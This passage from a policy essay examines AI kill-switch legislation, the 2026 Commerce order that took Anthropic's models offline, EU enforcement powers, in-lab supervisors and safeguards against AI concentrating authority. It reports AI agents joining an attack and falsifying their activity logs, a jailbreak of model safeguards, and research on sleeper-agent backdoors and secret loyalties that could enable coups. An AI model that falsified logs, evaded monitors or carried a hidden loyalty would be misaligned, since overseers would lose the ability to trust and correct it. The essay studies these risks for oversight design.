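The second difficulty is that some of the agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the attacker as a combination of OpenAI's GPT and an unreleased model. An unreleased model has no outside users and no revenue, so it isn't covered if the Secretary applies the tests to each model separately. Under that reading, even a very successful new model would not be covered until the January after its launch, because it earned nothing in the previous calendar year. If the Secretary instead adds up everything a company earns from large models, OpenAI is covered, but someone would still have to explain why an unreleased model counts. The power to rewrite the definitions by rule might settle this either way.

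If neither obstacle applied, the agents' conduct would probably qualify, even though they caused no deaths and nobody has reported damage near $100 million. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe agents falsifying their own activity logs, which fits the clause on hiding actions from a monitor.

An order would still have come too late. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, so its report would have been due on 4 August. Staff had seen forbidden traffic in late May, and a report on that within 15 days would have warned the government about a month before the break-in. But under the exclusion for testing, companies would not have to report that kind of event.

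The exclusion is sensible because developers need to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory, and they would test less if every success led to a government inspection. A narrower exclusion could keep that protection while the system stays inside the test environment and end it when the system reaches anything outside.

### The argument over a government switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sets out much of the case against a kill-switch law in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with an intrusion, and far more likely that officials would misuse it. He also expects companies to do what the law requires and then stop competing on safety. He fears the law would put American developers at a disadvantage because it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. He also worries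 that any government switch over a communications technology would threaten free speech. A 2010 proposal for an emergency internet switch failed partly for that reason and partly because it would have created a single point of failure.

The sponsors have argued for the bill mainly by saying that someone must be able to stop a dangerous system. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, emphasises developers' duty to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Moran told Roll Call that AI should keep advancing and that people must remain able to control what they build. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, pointed out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models.

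Thierer is right about speed. A Secretary who must first consult two other officials can't interrupt an attack that takes seconds, and probably can't interrupt one that takes an afternoon. But this objection applies to the emergency order and hardly to the duty to keep a working switch, which the company itself could use in a minute. Congress could enact that duty without also authorizing emergency orders.

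The worry about misuse is harder to answer, because the clause on unintended goals could cover many small faults, and a Secretary could choose which companies' faults to act on. The bill's defenders can fairly reply that the government already claims the power to switch off models, with far less procedure. The government had used that power six weeks before Lieu introduced his bill.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

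On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

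Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person anywhere in the world use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

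Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, claimed that the technique made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was testing its own product, although others could repeat the test.

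Lutnick's letter relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated giving someone access to a model as an export. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill then in Congress would have granted the power that Lutnick assumed the department already had. The regulation also applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the order covered every foreigner.

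Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the government's closest argument, which is that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because a rival can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the department's own rules exclude compiled software from the equivalent control on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can partly work out the original code from it. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing was novel and uncertain.

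In a letter of 18 June, House members asked the Commerce Department, among other things, whether it had followed the interagency consultation and public notice described in the 2018 law (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that the order was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said it was based on the government's own risk evaluation.

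The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. Until then, the order had barred some staff who might have helped repair the model from using it. Rozenshtein had pointed out this problem in the order's first days. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the department lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

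By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It also announced that it would give the government earlier access to new models, share information about misuse and set aside computing power for government research. Lutnick described the two weeks' work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another company could meet a requirement that its filter pass a stated test, but not a requirement to align with a government's interests, because the government decides what those interests are.

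No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the case was dismissed once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The power therefore remains as legally uncertain as before, and companies have to plan for its use. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the distribution of their models if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing them to the government first.

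The stop itself worked very well, with one signature taking two models offline worldwide on a Friday evening. But it was a poor exercise of collective authority, because Congress had set no standard for when to stop a model, nobody outside the executive had to confirm the facts, and the company learned the conditions for restarting only by negotiating. Both sides wanted a power of this kind to exist. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive had argued that government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism.

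H.R. 9917 would not have filled this gap. A user tricking a model into finding software flaws is probably not a covered incident, since the model is pursuing the user's goal and has harmed nobody yet. The bill also doesn't limit the export route, so a Secretary of Commerce could send the same letter again. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill from July, comes closer to filling the gap. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's AI development when its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This allows action before the harm, but gives whoever decides what is imminent wide discretion. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic author is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner.

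### What the European Commission can do

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its enforcement powers over them began in August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, test the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger.

The Commission may then require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first open a structured dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A developer that ignores a required measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

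The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but in urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards. Ten working days is two weeks, and the Fable dispute was nearly over by then. The European procedure therefore seems better suited to a model with a persistent flaw than to an attack in progress, unless officials are willing to call the matter urgent and defend that decision later.

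The European law gives a company much more to rely on than Lutnick's letter does. The company knows which body decides, what evidence that body can demand, and that an accepted commitment can end the case. The law also lets the Commission act before an incident, unlike H.R. 9917. But these powers too are aimed at models on the market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a clear rule for a dangerous model that a company is still testing.

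### A supervisor inside the laboratory

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing the authority to stop a system closer to it, in an independent team inside each frontier laboratory. The team would have the same access as an employee and could halt a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, and letting agents work outside their test environment. The last item would have applied to OpenAI's agents whether or not they had been released, so the proposal covers the situation where both the American bill and the European law are weakest.

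The proposal is modelled on bank supervision, in which a supervisor works inside the bank but doesn't depend on it for money. Laboratories would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to pay the supervisory team. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person would have the authority to stop the system and would not report to the chief executive.

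Leading laboratories have already promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this a good step, but an evaluator who disagrees can only warn or publish.

They would judge any claim to control by whether it has a named owner of the decision, a date on which the arrangement takes effect, a number that someone else can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. They warn against scoring a supervisor by how often it stops a system, since frequent stops may mean either close attention or careless work earlier in the process.

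The Fable order does surprisingly well by this standard. It had an owner, Lutnick, and a date, and it proved that the stop works, so it lacks only the number. The test is good at exposing controls that exist only on paper, but it doesn't show whether the owner is entitled to that control. A group that wants collective authority needs a fifth entry for the rule, agreed by the group, that gave the owner the power.

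The proposal also has weaknesses. A single holder may be unreachable when needed, though deputies would solve this. A supervisor may also leave its power unused. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and taken many lesser steps, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Since the arrangement would begin as a contract, a laboratory could decline to renew it after an unwelcome stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that it needs legislation to last. They point out that American bank supervision also began by agreement, when the New York clearing house examined its members and expelled those that failed.

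A laboratory could take the first step alone by publishing a table of who holds each power to stop a system, who can override it, and who is told about the override. Adding who may restart the system would require one more column.

### Making emergency powers run out

An emergency order that continues until someone cancels it tends to stay in force. An expiry date does little to prevent this if the person who holds the power can also extend it. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency ends unless the president renews it each year, but the president alone decides whether to renew it. An emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

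Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stronger rule for terrorist attacks in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone only until the legislature could meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that those voting on an extension don't hear only the government's account.

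Requiring a larger majority for each extension works because fear fades. Almost everyone votes for emergency powers just after an attack, but six months later a small minority can end them, so a government that still needs the powers has to persuade its opponents or pass an ordinary law. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly and later ones need 60%.

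Such a rule might have let Lutnick act alone on the Fable order for a week. Congress would then have had to vote by 19 June, and the government would have had to show members its evidence. The government might have won the vote easily, but people who could question both sides would have heard the disagreement over how serious the flaw was while the order was still in force.

The rule would need to change before it could apply to AI. In Ackerman's scheme, people get their ordinary freedoms back when an emergency lapses. If an order stopping an AI system lapsed, the system would start again, and it may be as dangerous as it was when it was stopped. At the 80% stage, 21 members of a 100-member parliament could let it restart by voting against renewal, so a company would need to persuade only 21 people.

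A designer can deal with this by separating the official's emergency power from the restrictions on the system. The power to act without a vote would expire on Ackerman's schedule, but the system would stay restricted until it passed a test written in advance by a body other than the official who stopped it. If that body had not decided by a fixed date, the system could run at a small fraction of its normal scale, as the ministry's agents do after a circuit breaker trips. This would protect the company from indefinite delay by a regulator and the public from a full restart because a vote fell short.

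This makes most sense for systems whose failure could do permanent damage. For an agent that books meeting rooms, letting the stop expire and accepting an occasional double booking would be better.

### How a group can decide in time

A parliament can keep much of its authority over fast events by deciding in advance. It might resolve in March that officials must halt a ministry's AI agents whenever payments to unfamiliar accounts pass a certain level, and that three named officials may restart them after a specified check. A halt in July that takes three minutes is then still parliament's decision. But nobody can foresee every fault, and vague rules, such as one that refers to "imminent catastrophic risk", leave the choice to whoever applies them.

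Parliament could keep a standing panel of its members on call for faults that nobody foresaw. The panel could confirm or end an official's stop within a few hours, and its decision would hold until the full parliament met. If the panel has nine members and each has an 80% chance of joining a call in time, at least five will join about 98% of the time. The panel should include the opposition and change its membership regularly, because permanent members would become too close to the ministry's officials. It also needs its own technical staff, or it will hear about each fault only from the people responsible for that fault.

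Lau and colleagues describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House of Representatives, with more than two dozen members from both parties. When an AI system fails, the caucus is meant to quickly find out what happened and inform Congress. It has no power to stop or restart a system, but it could shorten the time Congress takes to understand an incident, which is often most of the delay.

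AI might also help larger groups reach agreement faster. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement that did best in a simulated vote, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. Over 5,000 people in Britain took part in the research. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

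A 56% preference is modest, but a machine can write statements for a thousand groups at once, which no human mediator can do. The machine didn't check facts, however. The two sides in the Fable dispute disagreed about what the flaw allowed an attacker to do, and a statement everyone could accept would not have answered that question.

A larger exercise followed in early 2025 in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky. Nearly 8,000 residents offered about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast over a million votes on them. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to sort and summarise the results. The exercise took about a month, which is fast for a public consultation of this size. That would be quick enough to review the terms on which a ministry uses agents, but much too slow to ratify a decision to stop a system.

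Whoever owns such a tool can steer the result without changing any votes. The drafting model determines which compromises people see, and if keeping a system switched off is never among them, nobody will choose it. Small influences can also change people's opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write about social media, some with an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Those who used the assistant wrote more in favour of that side, and their own opinions, measured afterwards, had shifted towards it.

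The tool's owner has a clear conflict of interest if it also builds frontier models, as Google does. A panel deciding whether to restart a company's system should not rely on that company's software to summarise the panel's views. It could run two tools from unrelated suppliers on the same opinions and compare the drafts, and any member should be able to put a rival text to the vote. The members would also have to vote on the final wording themselves, because the second model's prediction of how they would vote is only good enough for choosing a draft.

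## Keeping automated systems from concentrating authority

Before the ministry had agents, a minister who wanted to withhold pensions from a town because of how it voted would have needed many officials to cooperate. Now the minister only needs someone to add a line to the agents' instructions. The ministry's holds, circuit breakers and reviewers may not catch this, because the agents would be following their instructions.

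Suppose 30 officials used to handle the town's claims, and each had a 5% chance of refusing the order or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one would do so is 79%. If two engineers can change the instructions, and each is as likely to object as an official was, the chance falls to about 10%. The 5% is invented, and real officials influence one another, but having fewer people involved will usually mean fewer chances for someone to object.

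Authority can also concentrate because speed favours a president or cabinet over parliament and the courts, or because a small group has AI systems that nobody else can match. These problems need different safeguards. Faster courts, for example, can't stop an order that stays secret.

### Officials who could refuse

Street-level bureaucrats, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term, deal with citizens directly and have real discretion over what they receive. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch agencies lost most of these officials long before current AI. In what the paper calls a screen-level bureaucracy, officials mostly enter data and follow the computer. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and the key staff are the people who design it.

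Dutch student grants went through all of these stages. Officials originally decided who was gifted and poor enough for a grant, and they often knew the students. After the grants department began using computers in the mid-1960s, it had to standardise one step after another. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and from then on a person considered an application only if the student objected.

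Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could drop the case, and a judge could take the circumstances into account. Under the new system, a camera recorded the number plate and a central agency sent a fixed fine. The new law stopped prosecutors from reducing a fine when a driver showed that a road sign was missing.

These changes gave power to Parliament and the system's designers as well as ministers. Parliament gained because software applied Parliament's detailed rules more exactly than officials had. The designers gained because they had to turn vague legal terms into definitions a computer could use. Bovens and Zouridis give the example of students' travel expenses, where an administrative court rejected the interpretation that designers had built into the system. They ask who checks such choices and to whom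 the designers answer.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when that check fails. Services Australia's predecessor compared benefit claims with annual tax records, spreading each person's income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then honestly claimed benefits appeared to have hidden A$1,000 of income every fortnight. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies with employers, but the new system sent a notice and left the person to disprove the debt. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

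Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law, and in 2017 a compliance officer wrote to the head of the department to warn that debts were wrong. But by then the system could issue notices without her cooperation. Tribunal members also ruled against the method that year. The department accepted those rulings case by case without appealing, so the question did not reach a higher court until the government conceded a case in November 2019. A royal commission (2023) found the scheme neither fair nor legal.

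A court ruling can correct every automated decision at once, which is an advantage over correcting thousands of officials. In Robodebt, the department lost that advantage by treating each ruling as applying to only one person.

AI could extend this change to work that needs judgment. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed rules, and left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would follow. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) gives an early military example. In the Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse video, 20 people now do work that used to take 2,000, so far fewer people might notice if the video were used unlawfully.

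O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, explain why human subordinates sometimes resist. American officials have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, may face prosecution under a later president if they comply, and have their own moral commitments. Some also leak. The My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib became public because people inside the government spoke up. An AI system has none of these reasons to resist unless someone builds in a substitute. This concern is mostly a forecast, since O'Keefe and colleagues also observe that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch as of May 2026.

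Officials who resist are not always defending collective authority. One Dutch official saw a student arrive by car and decided that he could pay for his own education. Girls could receive smaller grants than boys on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. Officials may also obstruct a policy that voters chose, and many have carried out terrible orders without complaint. The ministry needs another way for unlawful orders to be refused or exposed, without bringing back officials' power to favor students they liked.

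### Why speed favours executives

The political scientist William Scheuerman developed the main argument before AI agents existed. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Constitutions give legislatures and courts slow procedures so that they can deliberate, while they expect the executive to act quickly.
2. Technology and economic life speed up, so more decisions seem unable to wait.
3. Those decisions go to the executive.
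4. The slower branches review them late or not at all, and the executive's temporary answer becomes the rule.

Scheuerman's *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* distinguishes faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of everyday life, though he thinks they reinforce one another. A written constitution is especially exposed to this acceleration because its drafters have to make rules for an indefinitely long future. When formal amendment is too slow, the constitution changes in other ways, usually with less public participation. His later book applies the argument to the separation of powers, according to Rhuthmos' *W. Scheuerman, Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* goes further, claiming that executives already push parliaments and courts aside for slowing decisions down.

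The timing problem is real, but it is harder to show that speed caused the shift in power. In *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a research proposal on democracy and acceleration, Van Kersbergen notes that theories of social acceleration lack causal and empirical precision. American emergency powers illustrate the difficulty. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 continuing national emergencies. Speed may explain when a president declared an emergency, but it can't explain why Congress left it in place for decades. Party loyalty, or relief at not having to decide, seems a better explanation.

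The case that speed is the problem may be stronger for courts. The Fable order, for example, ended before any judge had ruled on it. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that automated government action could often finish before a court can forbid it. People would then have to seek compensation, which is harder to win from the federal government and may not repair the harm.

Rozenshtein describes five ways in which AI could strengthen the American presidency. Four of them widen what a president can do:

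- **Emergencies.** AI-enabled attacks could become so frequent that emergency powers never lapse, and the president's own AI systems might decide what counts as an emergency.
- **Enforcement.** Congress set harsh penalties knowing that officials would ignore most small violations. If software detects and punishes all of them, the law becomes much harsher without any new vote.
- **Information.** The government could send every citizen a different persuasive message, and American free-speech law does not limit how much the government itself may say.
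- **National security.** Secrecy keeps Congress and the courts from seeing military AI, and they might not understand it if they could.

The fifth concerns control over the government. According to unitary executive theory, the American constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to direct everyone who uses it. No president has been able to direct nearly three million employees, since even a hard-working one can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts that checks every memo in every agency, giving the president an "opinion" on wetland permits and organic labels.

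The administration has already taken an early step towards this. In 2025 it emailed federal employees, offering a choice between stricter conditions and resignation. DOGE, its cost-cutting unit, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies, and later used AI to judge whether employees' descriptions of their week showed essential work. Rozenshtein infers that the same technology could assess loyalty. That is plausible, but he does not report anyone using it that way, and the model of the president's preferences is still hypothetical.

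Rozenshtein rejects an argument that supporters of the unitary executive might make for such a model, which is that the president and vice president are the only officials the whole country elects. One problem is that voters choose a president on a few large issues, so a model's guess about organic labels is weak evidence of what they wanted. Voters also elect Congress, which wrote the laws the agencies are supposed to follow.

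Acting faster does not always give the president more control. In one of Rozenshtein's scenarios, an American military AI detects a foreign intrusion into the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and disrupts the attacker's military networks within three minutes. An officer learns of it a minute later, and the president hears at breakfast. By then, both Congress and the president have lost the chance to object. Whoever wrote the authorisation, perhaps months earlier, made the real decision, so Congress had time to insist on seeing it.

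### Exclusive access to capable systems

A small group could also use AI to take power outright. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three conditions that would make this easier:

- AI systems are openly loyal to the leaders of an institution. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and each can refuse. A head of state would need them less if AI systems that obeyed only the head of state did their jobs.
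- AI systems have secret loyalties. Someone who trains a model could make it appear to serve an army or a government while it advances that person's interests. If AI systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people have exclusive access to capabilities that would help in a coup, such as planning, hacking and weapons design.

The conditions can reinforce one another. A company's leaders might use their exclusive access to a model to hide a loyalty in the systems they sell to the army. Davidson and colleagues also expect the leading group to pull further ahead if AI systems start doing most AI research, because the group with the best system could improve it faster than its rivals could improve theirs.

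Nobody is known to have taken over a country this way, but researchers have trained hidden behaviour into models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Responding to a date is much simpler than serving one person's interests for years in situations they never foresaw, so the experiment shows only that part of the danger is technically possible.

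Auditors have had some success in detecting hidden aims in AI systems. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a concealed aim, and three found it. The team that failed could use the model but could not examine its internal workings or its training data. An army that buys AI systems should therefore insist that its auditors be able to examine both, and the auditors should be independent of the supplier.

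Whether exclusive access would be enough for a coup depends on how long the lead lasts and how much of the state still relies on people. A group that is three months ahead has little time to plan and act. Even with an excellent plan, it would need forces to occupy places such as the parliament building, and most armies still need human soldiers for that. Automating the soldiers' work would therefore make exclusive access far more dangerous than it is now.

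### Losing influence without a seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose collective authority even if nobody tried to take it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

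If AI systems can do the work that firms and governments now rely on people to do, competition encourages everyone to use them. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind others. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain what they mean. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens.

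The best existing comparison for states that may come to live on AI revenue is states that live on oil revenue, which often depend less on their citizens and give them less say. Norway is an encouraging exception, probably in part because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. This suggests that countries should decide how citizens will control AI revenue before that revenue becomes large.

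Safeguards against a coup may not help here. If the minister, the auditor and the opposition all agree that the agents make better decisions, requiring three signatures instead of one will not prevent the transfer of authority. Some remedies could make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, it gains economic power over them while becoming less dependent on them.

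Kulveit and colleagues have stronger evidence that the economy has depended on people than that this dependence will decline. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, which supports the first claim but also means that the predicted decline had not yet appeared in this measure when they wrote. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to struggle to coordinate a response, which is a forecast about politics as much as technology.

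### Requiring several people to approve a system's instructions

If a single person can redirect the ministry's agents, an obvious remedy is to require several people to approve any change to the agents' instructions. The approvers might be a ministry official, an auditor appointed by parliament, and an opposition nominee. The nominee has a reason to refuse an order to punish opposition towns, and so may be a better safeguard than several extra engineers.

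The chatbot Grok shows why changes to an AI system need review. In May 2025 it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Its owner, xAI, said that someone had changed its instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 in the morning, bypassing the company's review process. The company promised to publish the instructions and prevent employees from changing them without review. In July another update led Grok to praise Hitler, and xAI said the faulty code was active for 16 hours. Reading a change may not be enough, so reviewers have to test what it does.

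The ministry could run a proposed change on a copy of last month's claims and list everyone whose payment would differ. If a harmless-looking new definition of "resident" would cut off 4,000 people in one town, the three reviewers would see that before any pensioner lost a payment.

A minister could still defeat the rule by replacing the reviewers, so the minister should not be able to appoint or dismiss a majority of them. The supplier could also replace the underlying model without changing the instructions, or someone with access to the data could mark everyone in the town as under investigation for fraud. The rule therefore has to cover the model, the tools, the thresholds and bulk changes to the data, as well as the written instructions.

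Requiring all three reviewers could also delay an urgent repair for too long. If each has an 80% chance of being available on a given day, all three are available only about half the time. As with emergency stops, one reviewer could halt payments alone, but the halt would end after a day unless the others agreed.

### Sending logs to a separate branch

Parliament's auditor can't investigate an instruction that the ministry deletes. The agents could therefore send the auditor a record of every payment and every change in their instructions as they work. To keep the ministry from turning off this reporting, the bank could refuse any payment without a receipt from the auditor's system.

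O'Keefe and colleagues suggest researching whether government AI could update congressional committees in real time, comply automatically with subpoenas, or report abuses to Congress by itself. Automatic reports would partly replace the leaks that once came from officials, but somebody would have to decide what counts as an abuse, and false reports could overwhelm the committees.

The executive could avoid scrutiny by classifying the logs or moving sensitive work to a system that keeps none. DiNapoli (2026), responding to Rozenshtein, warns that an AI model centred on the president's office could reshape government records as well as decisions. An agent that writes its own log might also falsify it, as OpenAI's agents did, so the bank should record each payment separately.

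Even accurate logs are useless if nobody reads them. The auditor would receive 288,000 payment records a day, and a parliamentary majority loyal to the minister might leave them unread. Opposition members should therefore be able to order a search without the majority's consent. The auditor would also hold a file on every pensioner in the country, and concentrating that much information is dangerous. Removing names until they are needed for a search would reduce the danger but not eliminate it.

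### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as conscientious officials sometimes do. Davidson and colleagues want developers to add a rule against helping with coups to the documents that govern their models' behaviour, and to test whether the models follow it. The idea is strongest for plainly unlawful acts, such as firing on a parliament or hiding votes, and much weaker for Robodebt, where the government maintained for years that its method was legal.

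Somebody has to tell the system what the law is, and a president's lawyers could supply an opinion that permits almost anything. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore ask whether the office that writes such opinions for the US government needs reform. Rozenshtein notes that engineers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means.

Leaders can get around a refusal by dividing an unlawful plan into harmless-looking tasks, retraining the model, or using one that never refuses. The last is easy when a developer has released a capable model for anyone to run. Rozenshtein observes that Meta could not prevent the government from using Llama. In war, an enemy might trigger refusals by making a lawful target look like a hospital.

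An agent's ability to refuse orders also gives power to whoever trained it. A company could train a government's agents to treat an investigation of that company as unlawful. For most work, it would be safer for an agent to pause the action and refer it to an official outside the chain of command than to refuse. If the ministry's agents did this with 0.1% of payments, officials would receive 288 cases a day. At three minutes each, two people could handle nearly all of them. The agents should also obey a court that rules an order lawful, because otherwise there would be no way to appeal their refusal.

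When an AI system is asked to help with a coup, a firm refusal makes more sense than a referral, because the people receiving referrals may be part of the plot. Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader could try to remove such protections on the way to power. They still think the protections are worth setting up early, while most people who might later be tempted to seize power don't yet know whether the protections will constrain them or their rivals.

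### Comparable tools for legislatures and courts

Slower branches of government can recover some of their influence if they get AI tools as capable as the executive's. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest studying whether AI could help Congress draft and negotiate legislation faster, and whether courts might need to improve their AI capabilities faster than the executive does. Judges with access to expertise comparable to an agency's would also have less reason to defer to the agency.

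Even simple software might have helped with Robodebt. It could have counted how often tribunal members rejected the same calculation and alerted a parliamentary committee that the department kept losing without changing its method. Getting the committee to act would have been the difficult part.

The executive can defeat these tools by withholding data, since even an excellent model can reveal little about records it never receives. A supplier could sell the ministry a better model than it sells parliament. Legislators could also choose not to use the tools. Congress has hundreds of members who often put their party ahead of the institution, and Rozenshtein notes that both parties want presidential power when they hold the presidency. A president can veto laws that restrict the executive's AI, and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto are rare.

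Courts are also hard to speed up, because their procedures protect people who need time to answer. An AI tool can help a judge read 10,000 pages overnight, but the defendant's lawyer still needs time to find a witness. Requiring automated action to wait while a court considers an urgent request would often help more than making the court faster. The judge would decide when the hold ends and would have to reject frivolous requests quickly.

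### Reasons to expect power to spread

AI may give ordinary people capabilities that only governments and large companies used to have. A pensioner with a good AI legal assistant could challenge a wrong debt without paying a lawyer, and Robodebt might have collapsed sooner if 100,000 people had done so. Models that anyone can run also make it harder for one company to decide who gets help.

People with equal access to a model can still have unequal power, because a ministry can run a million copies while a pensioner runs one. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI as currently developed tends to centralise power, because data centres and models are easier to control than the skills of millions of people. Open models weaken the supplier's control, but they remove the supplier as a possible check, as happened with Llama. How far power spreads therefore depends on who has computing power and the legal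 authority to use it.

A more promising argument is that overseers may gain most from AI because they start with so few people. A committee with ten staff would gain more from the equivalent of 50 analysts than a ministry that already employs 3,000 officials. Rozenshtein illustrates what AI can do for the powerful with FINRA, which oversees American brokers and uses algorithms to examine 600 billion transactions a day. But FINRA is equally an example of an overseer keeping up with an industry that acts in microseconds. It can do this because brokers have to hand over their records, which presidents often refuse to do.

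AI can also make government follow the law more closely. Bovens and Zouridis cite research showing that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported the decision-making. If parliament writes clear rules and an independent court can correct the software, automation may strengthen collective authority over the officials who used to favour some applicants.

Some people will argue that safety requires central control, because a model that can help someone build a weapon should not be available to everyone, and a dangerous system is easier to stop when only a few organisations run it. This is a strong argument against releasing every capable model. Anthropic, for example, limits access to Mythos 5. But restricting access for safety also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

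The conflict is smaller if the people who hold a system don't also decide how to use it. One secure facility could run a dangerous model while the legislature, a court and independent auditors share the authority to approve its use. Davidson and colleagues similarly propose sharing capabilities with several independent parties. The arrangement fails if all those parties answer to the same leader, so it protects a country with independent institutions better than one that has already lost them.

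### Signs that authority is moving

An auditor or a parliamentary committee could check for these signs each year. Most have innocent explanations, so a change should prompt an investigation before anyone draws conclusions.

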